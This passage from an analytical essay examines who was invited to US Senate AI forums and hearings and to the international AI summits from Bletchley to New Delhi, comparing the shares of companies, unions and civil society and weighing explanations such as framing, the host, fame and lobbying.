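Nine forums are very few. Replacing or reclassifying two guests at the eighth could have put its company share anywhere between 29 and 53 per cent, and 53 per cent would have been the highest of the nine. Classifying guests is a problem even when they are famous. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 of the 22 main guests at the opening forum as technology chief executives. It described Eric Schmidt as Google's chief executive and Bill Gates as Microsoft's, though both had left those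 jobs years earlier, and it put Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among the researchers and advocates.

The order of the forums also matters. The eighth took place on the last day of the series, after almost three months of complaints about the first. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth, told Miller that she had been unhappy with the balance of the first and was glad that later ones had more diverse voices. The hosts may have learned from the criticism, so an earlier forum on catastrophe might have had a different guest list.

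The hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, also wrote in their roadmap that they wanted a similar mix at every forum, whatever its theme. If the senators acted on this aim, the theme probably had less effect on the balance between sectors. A frontier-risk framing could therefore have a larger effect at a meeting whose hosts had no such aim.

### What Congress's witness lists usually look like

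Company witnesses outnumbered union witnesses at congressional hearings long before frontier AI became a concern in Congress. For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You collected the names of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, and sorted nearly all of them into 18 types by employer or organisation. The table shows the types most relevant here.

| Type of witness | Share, 1960–2018 |
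|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Non-profits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Unions | 2.3% |

At congressional hearings, corporations and trade associations together had almost seven witnesses for every union witness. Unions were better represented relative to business at the Insight Forums, where companies and business associations had 77 guests and unions had 16, a ratio of less than five to one.

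The 2023 hearings were closer to normal. The three Judiciary hearings and the six others compared earlier had 37 witnesses, one of whom represented a union. At the long-run rate, 37 witnesses would include an average of 0.8 union witnesses. That rate is low enough to explain why Senators Blumenthal and Hawley called no union to a series of three-person panels, without a theory about frontier risk.

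Habit can explain why companies outnumbered unions at the forums, but not why so many companies came. The forums had hardly any government officials, so a fair comparison leaves officials out of the historical figures too. Without federal, congressional, state and local officials, corporations historically made up about 16 per cent of witnesses and unions about 4 per cent. At the forums, their shares were 39 and 9 per cent, more than twice as high for both groups.

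The stage of the debate may be part of the answer. Ban and colleagues compared House hearings about a specific bill with hearings held before there was one, allowing for differences between committees, issues and periods. Committees without a bill invited relatively more researchers, officials and corporations, while those with a bill invited relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups. The researchers argue that committees first want to understand a subject and later want to know who will support or oppose a particular law. The Insight Forums were meant to inform future bills, so this pattern would favour companies and academics whatever the senators thought about catastrophe. The pattern would not explain the unions' unusually large share.

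Congress also has less help in finding independent experts than it once did. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science. Ban and colleagues found that the two House committees that had used the office most then cut their share of witnesses from universities and think tanks by at least 24 per cent compared with other committees. The researchers suggest that these committees had lost the people who helped them find suitable scientists. Staff without that help might well rely more on names they already know, but the study covers hearings only up to 2018, so it cannot show that this happened at the forums.

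### Why did unions have places in Washington but not at Bletchley?

The eighth forum and the Bletchley Park summit covered similar subjects five weeks apart. Companies had similar shares, with 41 per cent of the guests at the forum and 47 per cent of the non-governmental organisations at the summit. But the forum had one union guest among 17 people, while the summit had no unions among its 86 non-governmental organisations. At the forum's rate, it would have had about five. A meeting that focuses on catastrophe can evidently still include unions.

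The format is a possible reason why unions got places at the Senate forums but not at the British summit. The senators held nine forums and could give unions five places at the one on work, whereas the British government held only one summit. But the AFL-CIO's technology institute also attended the forums on innovation and catastrophic risk, so unions did not need a forum on work to get a place. The summit was also much larger than any of the forums. Its format can explain why unions had fewer opportunities in Britain, but hardly why they got no place at all.

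The hosts' politics are a more promising explanation. Schumer led the Senate's Democrats, and Rishi Sunak led a Conservative government. Ban and colleagues found that when Democrats controlled the House, unions made up a larger share of witnesses and trade associations a smaller share. Their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, argues that partisanship and close competition for power shape what information legislators collect.

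Party alone does not explain the difference. A Democrat also chaired the Judiciary hearings that had no union witnesses, and the only union witness at the other six hearings appeared in the House, which Republicans controlled. Sunak's party had worked with unions on the furlough scheme. The difference may have depended more on what the hosts had promised. Schumer named labour on the opening morning among the groups he wanted to hear from, while British officials asked for guests who had already thought about frontier AI.

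This suggests that both the framing and the host affected whether unions were invited. Unions have no obvious claim to a place at a meeting about frontier risk, so they depend on a host who wants them there anyway. The senators did, and the British government apparently did not. It is impossible to say how much each factor contributed, because the comparison covers only one summit and one series of forums, which also differed in country, size and purpose.

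### Famous names

Organisers may simply have wanted famous guests. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the other guests drew far more senators to the opening forum than attended any later one. If Schumer wanted to interest the Senate in AI, inviting celebrities first was sensible.

There is some evidence that fame affects politicians in this way. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts about how the industry influences American AI policy. In seven of the 17 interviews, the interviewees were concerned about the status of technical experts or company leaders. One interviewee at a European think tank thought elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". The remark fits the opening forum well but not the ninth, since few voters would have recognised the heads of Shield AI or Vannevar Labs.

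Suresh Venkatasubramanian told The Daily Beast that the first forum would set the tone, and that its many industry guests clearly showed whose voices Congress took more seriously. Even if the hosts chose those guests mainly for their fame, outsiders could reasonably read the list as a ranking of who mattered.

ChatGPT's fame could also explain both the guest lists and the concern about existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the distraction argument, questions whether talk of existential risk made technology executives prominent. It offers a simpler explanation for the investment boom, which is that ChatGPT increased interest in generative AI, and that interest led to more concern about existential risk. Similarly, ChatGPT could have made committees want to meet Sam Altman while also making more people worry about where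 the technology was going. The dates are consistent with this, because the White House hosted OpenAI and three other developers in early May 2023, before the extinction statement came out.

### Commitments from companies

A government that wants promises from companies has to talk to them. This explains the second day at Bletchley well, because the testing agreement needed the developers' consent.

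That explanation is weak for the Senate. Miller reports that nobody proposed or promised voluntary commitments at the opening forum, which people described as a conversation about how to frame the problems. Meta did announce on the day of the elections forum that it would require political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and Microsoft had announced measures to protect politicians against deepfakes the day before. Both companies had a guest at that forum. Senator Amy Klobuchar welcomed the announcements but said that Congress could not "just rely on voluntary steps". There is no sign that the hosts required such promises in exchange for an invitation.

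### Lobbying

Companies may also have got their places through lobbying, since senators' staff can more easily think of people they already meet regularly when they draw up a guest list. Wei and colleagues cite other researchers' count, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Experts brought up companies' efforts to set the agenda in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13.

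The study's closest link to an invitation involves Microsoft, where Schumer's former top aide had become a policy executive. Wei and colleagues say Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the opening forum, but the official list shows that Meta also had two, which weakens the example. Microsoft would probably have been invited without the aide's help, because it was one of the most important companies in AI and had a large stake in OpenAI.

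The interviews are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of who chose the guests. Wei and colleagues did not select the experts at random, and they contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked about policy in general and gave the experts a list of possible methods of influence to discuss. Most of the experts did not think regulatory capture had already happened in US AI policy.

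The experts' fears do not fit the theory that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. Most of the experts were more worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. They heard companies cite a race with China, the value of open-source software and the danger of holding back innovation. A company can use any of these arguments to get a meeting without mentioning extinction.

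News coverage suggests the same thing. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues analysed 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from around the time of the British, South Korean and French summits. They judged that 49 of the articles contained arguments that served to justify industry influence, and grouped these arguments under 11 headings. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that rules are needless red tape (15). None of the 11 was about catastrophic risk.

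The classification was partly a matter of judgement. The two people who read each article had identified exactly the same methods of influence in only 21 of the 100 before they discussed their differences. Birhane and colleagues also did not study invitations, and they say their work cannot show causes. Still, if fear of catastrophe had been one of the industry's main ways of gaining influence in these years, it would probably have had its own heading.

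### Who counts as knowledgeable?

Officials may also assume that people who criticise AI understand it less well than people who build it. Emily Bender told The Daily Beast it was "a myth" that only those who build AI know enough to inform regulation. Deborah Raji praised the organisers' efforts at balance, but had complained on social media about how few researchers were coming to the opening forum.

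An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that some companies encourage this assumption. The expert said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that engineers who really understand AI are not afraid of it. These claims would help companies get invited, but they play down AI's risks, which is the opposite of a frontier-risk framing.

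The guest lists give this explanation only limited support. Academics had four of the nine places at the Judiciary hearings, and two of them, Bengio and Russell, had called for a pause in AI development. The fourth forum included several critics with strong technical backgrounds, such as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argued that some AI products for screening job applicants do not work for anyone. The organisers clearly did not think all critics were ignorant. They may have seen the critics as experts on bias or faulty products but not on AI as a whole, which would explain why so few were at the opening forum, although no organiser says this in these sources.

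### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

The distraction argument also includes a claim about people's minds, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Two experiments were in the United States only, and the other was split equally between the United States and Britain.

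Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

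The headlines about extinction did make people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (five-point scale) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
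| How likely they are (ten-point scale) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (ten-point scale) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold after the correction and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

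This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about invitations. People can add a new worry without dropping an old one, whereas places at a meeting are limited. The participants were also members of the public who had just read some headlines, while the people who chose the guests had spent months talking to companies and researchers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding and choice of experts.

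Researchers could test this explanation more directly by asking officials to fill a fixed number of places from the same list of candidates. They would tell half the officials that the meeting was about frontier risk and the other half that it was about AI in general.

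## Did the guest lists change when later summits dropped the safety framing?

The summits after Bletchley Park are a rough test of whether the safety framing had kept unions and rights groups out, because governments continued the series but changed its subject. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) traces the change from the existential risks of frontier AI in 2023 to public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure in Paris in 2025. If the original framing had kept these groups out, they should have gained places as it received less attention. But the host and the size of the event also changed each time, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

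| Summit | Official emphasis | Reported size | How people got in | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusivity | 27 organisations from outside government | Invitation | None on the list |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | More than 1,000 guests from business and civil society | Invitation | At least two union leaders spoke |
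| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | "Impact", and wider access to AI | About 600,000 attendees | Open to the public, except on the main day | No high-level session for labour leaders |

### Seoul

The subject changed least at the second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted jointly. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) says discussions would still "focus on AI safety". Its *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) lists a broader title for the leaders' session, which includes the phrase "an Innovative and Inclusive Future".

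The Seoul guest list was less inclusive than Bletchley's. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list has nine academic and civil-society bodies and 18 companies and industry bodies. These companies and industry bodies made up 67 per cent of the organisations from outside government, compared with 47 per cent at Bletchley. One of the 18, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, counted as academia in 2023, but moving it back would only lower the share to 63 per cent.

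Safety groups did not gain from this at the expense of their critics. Only two of the nine bodies, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, were catastrophic-risk groups by the definitions used for Bletchley. Two others, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence, mainly studied or tested AI systems already in use. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Mozilla were on the Bletchley list but not on this one.

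The hosts had a practical reason to invite so many companies. They asked a "select number" of industry leaders to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). They also wanted new promises. Velasco and colleagues consider the summit's main result to be a set of safety commitments from companies in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. Because these commitments were about safety, we cannot tell from Seoul alone whether the companies were invited because of the summit's safety framing or because the hosts wanted commitments from them.

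The list may also be incomplete. It names 20 governments, but 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement on the second day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes a "mini summit" held partly online, so the list may leave out some who joined remotely.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* reported that experts and civil-society groups welcomed the emphasis on safety research, but questions remained about who was included and which risks had priority. These were much the same complaints as in 2023.

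### Paris

The French government dropped "safety" from the name of its event, the AI Action Summit, which it co-chaired with India. It planned to bring together almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from business and civil society, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The summit's closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, gives the number of countries as over 100.

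The organisers said they chose guests for their commitment to the summit's aims and "their desire to contribute actively to debate". This test was looser than the British one, but it still left the choice to the host.

People outside government had far more chances to take part in the preparations. Five working groups with more than 700 participants met regularly from the summer of 2024, and over 500 organisations attended five meetings for civil society. Before the summit opened, Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, wrote that it was "unprecedented in its inclusiveness", so she was describing the preparations rather than answering critics of the event.

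The working group on the future of work, one of five, included "international social partners", a European term for unions and employers' organisations. At the summit, Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, a federation that represents more than 20 million workers, joined a panel on the same subject. The other panellists included the heads of Airbus, the recruitment company Adecco and the International Labour Organization, according to UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025). Eric Manzi, deputy general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, also spoke at the summit, according to Scoop's *AI Action Summit*. His organisation had signed the 2023 letter to Rishi Sunak.

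Data workers were also represented. Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, presented African Tech Workers Rising, which organises people who label data and moderate content for technology companies. The group asked for living wages, safe conditions and union representation, according to UNI Global Union's *We're the unseen force behind AI*.

Unions had gained ground since Bletchley but were still not satisfied. UNI described Hoffman as "one of the few" participants who spoke directly for workers. The European Trade Union Confederation, which represents 45 million workers, wrote to Macron on the opening day to ask for better union representation at future AI summits. It also wanted governments to regulate AI at work and enforce competition law, if necessary by breaking up the largest technology companies, as Davies (2025) reported in *Major trade union group calls on Macron and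 AI Summit*.

Other unions held what VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) called a "counter-summit" at a theatre less than a kilometre away. They represented IT staff, postal workers, teachers and employees of the public job agency. The speakers VOA quoted talked about lost jobs and worse public services, not the guest list, so the event is not evidence that the summit's organisers had turned the unions away.

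The heads of large companies still attended. USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a summary by a US–India business group, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Brad Smith, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan.

The Paris summit also gave some guests more access than others. The first day was a forum for all kinds of guests, and the second was a meeting of heads of state and government, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The French government planned to admit some "high-level guests" from companies and civil society on the second day. Macron invited only his fellow leaders and a few prominent figures in AI to dinner at the Élysée Palace.

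Amba Kak, who had hoped at Bletchley for a broader group, went to Paris as a delegate with Sarah Myers West, her co-executive director at AI Now. Their *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* supported the French plan for public-interest AI but argued that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race elsewhere, in "closed door conversations". If they were right, even a balanced guest list would have had little effect on those terms.

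Two directors of the German rights group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp, also attended. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they objected to the message that the world needs more and bigger AI and lighter regulation, but did not complain that anyone had been left out. They thought the agenda that replaced safety suited the largest companies.

### New Delhi

The Indian government changed the name again, to the AI Impact Summit, and presented it as a chance to "democratise" AI. It was the first summit in the series open to people without an invitation. Around 600,000 people attended in person, with delegations from more than 100 countries, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a page by NeGD, the government's digital agency. The figure covers a week-long public exhibition, so we can infer little from it about who met the ministers.

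Civil society could take part through working groups and expert groups set up by the government, and through sessions that outside organisations ran as part of the official programme. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe one of these sessions, which they helped run and which drew more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments.

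The organisers did not admit civil society on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Hickok and colleagues wrote that the organisers had "granted" inclusion rather than negotiated it. Jeni Tennison, the head of Connected by Data, wrote in Deccan Herald that most other attendees could not get in either (*Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, 2026). The rule was therefore not aimed only at critics, though company heads were still admitted. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, listed Altman, Pichai, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the Indian industrialist Mukesh Ambani among those attending.

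The day before India's AI Impact Summit opened, Apar Gupta, founder of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the 793 public events in its programme. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Gupta (2026) found that government bodies helped to organise about 40 per cent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. If those figures do not overlap, everyone else organised about a quarter. Company heads had their own roundtable, but labour leaders and human rights defenders had no session of similar rank.

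IndiaAI, the government programme behind the summit, had invited proposals for preparatory events from non-profits, think tanks, civil-society organisations and industry or professional associations, among others. The invitation did not name unions, though a union could perhaps have applied under another category. A comment article in The Tribune, *India's AI ambition faces structural limits*, called the treatment of labour the summit's "most consequential silence".

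Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) statement went further and described engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights as "woefully absent from the start". That is hard to reconcile with the sessions Hickok and colleagues describe, unless the complaint is only about rights. Gupta's rough search of the programme supports this narrower reading, since words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main sessions.

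Timing and room allocation also affected who could be heard. Alondra Nelson, who had been at the second day of Bletchley, pointed out that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She made the point on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day, according to Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*

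Executives from Indian television networks and digital platforms also said the organisers had not invited them, and the technology ministry did not comment, according to Storyboard18's *Media, entertainment and gaming sectors kept out of India AI Impact Summit*. After the event, an Indian foreign ministry spokesman called it a grand success, with 20 world leaders and a strong focus on the global south, News On AIR (2026) reported. His reported remarks do not address the complaint about the main day.

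Tennison, whose organisation had helped write the letter to Sunak, concluded after the New Delhi summit that Bletchley, although "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", had come closest to bringing advocates of AI face to face with their critics. A few critics at a small table may have had more access to ministers than thousands did at an exhibition. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), attendees similarly said that far more people could get in than at earlier summits, but fewer policymaking leaders attended.

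### Did unions gain from the new theme or from the larger size?

The guest lists for Bletchley and Seoul included no unions, but the Paris list did. Paris was also many times larger, so either its size or the dropped safety framing could explain the difference.

The Paris summit's theme explains Hoffman's panel better than its size does. The panel was about the future of work, and its moderator, Sana de Courcelles, was the envoy in charge of that subject. A summit devoted to frontier models would have had no envoy for the future of work and probably no panel on it. New Delhi was far larger than Paris, yet Gupta found no comparable platform for labour leaders there, so a larger summit evidently doesn't guarantee them one.

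The host may have mattered too. The French government wrote that it wanted to promote responsible use of AI at work through "sustained social dialogue", or regular talks between employers and unions. A government with that aim would probably seek union guests for most summits. As in the comparison between Washington and London, it is hard to separate the influence of the organisers' chosen topics from that of their usual habits of consultation.

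Dropping the safety theme helped unions only when the host made work the theme instead, and it did not reduce the presence of company heads. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, offers a reason: France and India both treated their summits as trade events, with private investment as the main goal. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw reported more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges in his closing remarks, which fits this explanation. A government that wants data centres has to invite the people who pay for them, just as the British government had to invite the developers because it needed them to agree to tests.

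### What happened to safety researchers?

At the Paris summit, safety researchers became less central to the agenda but largely kept their places. If they had been taking places from critics in 2023, they should have lost them when the theme changed. "Trust in AI", one of the summit's five themes, covered safety and security, and its working group included more than 20 countries, some 50 civil-society organisations and about 30 companies.

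Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues, who included Yoshua Bengio and staff of several safety organisations, warned that the series' focus could drift and urged governments to keep advanced AI at its core. Dario Amodei attended the summit and afterwards called it a "missed opportunity" because it had not treated the risks with enough urgency. He runs a company, so he was not complaining as an excluded researcher. AlgorithmWatch, which belongs to the other camp and was also in Paris, made a very similar complaint that the summit had wasted its chance.

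By New Delhi, people working on AI ethics and on AI safety had both moved to the edges of the summits, as the focus turned towards investment and national industry. Alanoca and Okolo observed that events outside the main programme, such as AI Safety Connect and a symposium on public participation in AI research, had become more established meeting places for both groups. This does not fit the idea that the two groups were competing for a fixed number of places.

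### An American hearing on growth and competition

At least one American meeting had a much more one-sided guest list after the subject changed. On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on computing power and innovation, called "Winning the AI Race". All four witnesses were company executives: Altman, Su, Smith and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. According to USISPF, the first three had also been in Paris that February.

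Business representatives held half of the places at the same committee's transparency hearing in September 2023 and all of the places at this later hearing, which was not framed around frontier risk.

Republicans had won control of the Senate in between, so the party in charge may explain the change just as well as the subject does. One hearing is also very little evidence. The hotel workers' leader testified that October before another Republican-led committee, at a hearing partly about workers.

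### Proposals for choosing guests at future summits

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that some European officials had doubted the series should continue and told the think tank after the Paris summit that they might ask to concentrate on other international bodies instead.

Velasco and colleagues set out four ways to choose participants. The host can decide alone, which is quick but may look like favouritism. Governments can agree fixed criteria for membership, combine a permanent core with guests chosen by the host, or admit every country. The memo's two-track proposal combines fixed criteria with the model of a permanent core and guests.

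The criteria for the first track, on advanced AI, could include a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its supply of experts and its regulations. Using these criteria, the memo suggests 15 countries and the European Union, with no members from Africa or Latin America. The members would choose the hosts and set the track's agenda. Leading AI companies would join them, as observers if only governments could be full members. The case for this is that a small group can reach agreements and needs the companies' cooperation to carry them out. But it would also make the companies' advantage on the second day at Bletchley permanent, while most other participants would have to use the second track.

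Hickok and colleagues propose the reverse, "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. They complain that governments and civil society already meet in separate tracks and that what happens in one hardly affects the other. They also want a standard procedure for collecting and using outside contributions. The summits have no permanent secretariat, and governments confirmed Switzerland as host only during the New Delhi summit, which left campaigners little time to plan or raise money.

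Alanoca and Okolo want organisers to choose dates that suit people from different regions, involve civil society in designing the agenda, and help participants who cannot easily get a visa or afford to stay in one of the world's most expensive cities. Tennison hopes that Switzerland's experience of direct democracy will make it more willing to give the public a voice, but expects little if organisers again leave the planning to the last minute.

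The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), published a month before the New Delhi summit, was less optimistic about better procedures. It said the summits offered civil society only "a narrow band of opportunity", and on unequal terms. On that view, admitting many more critics to the Geneva summit might change little unless governments also dealt with the market power of the largest companies.
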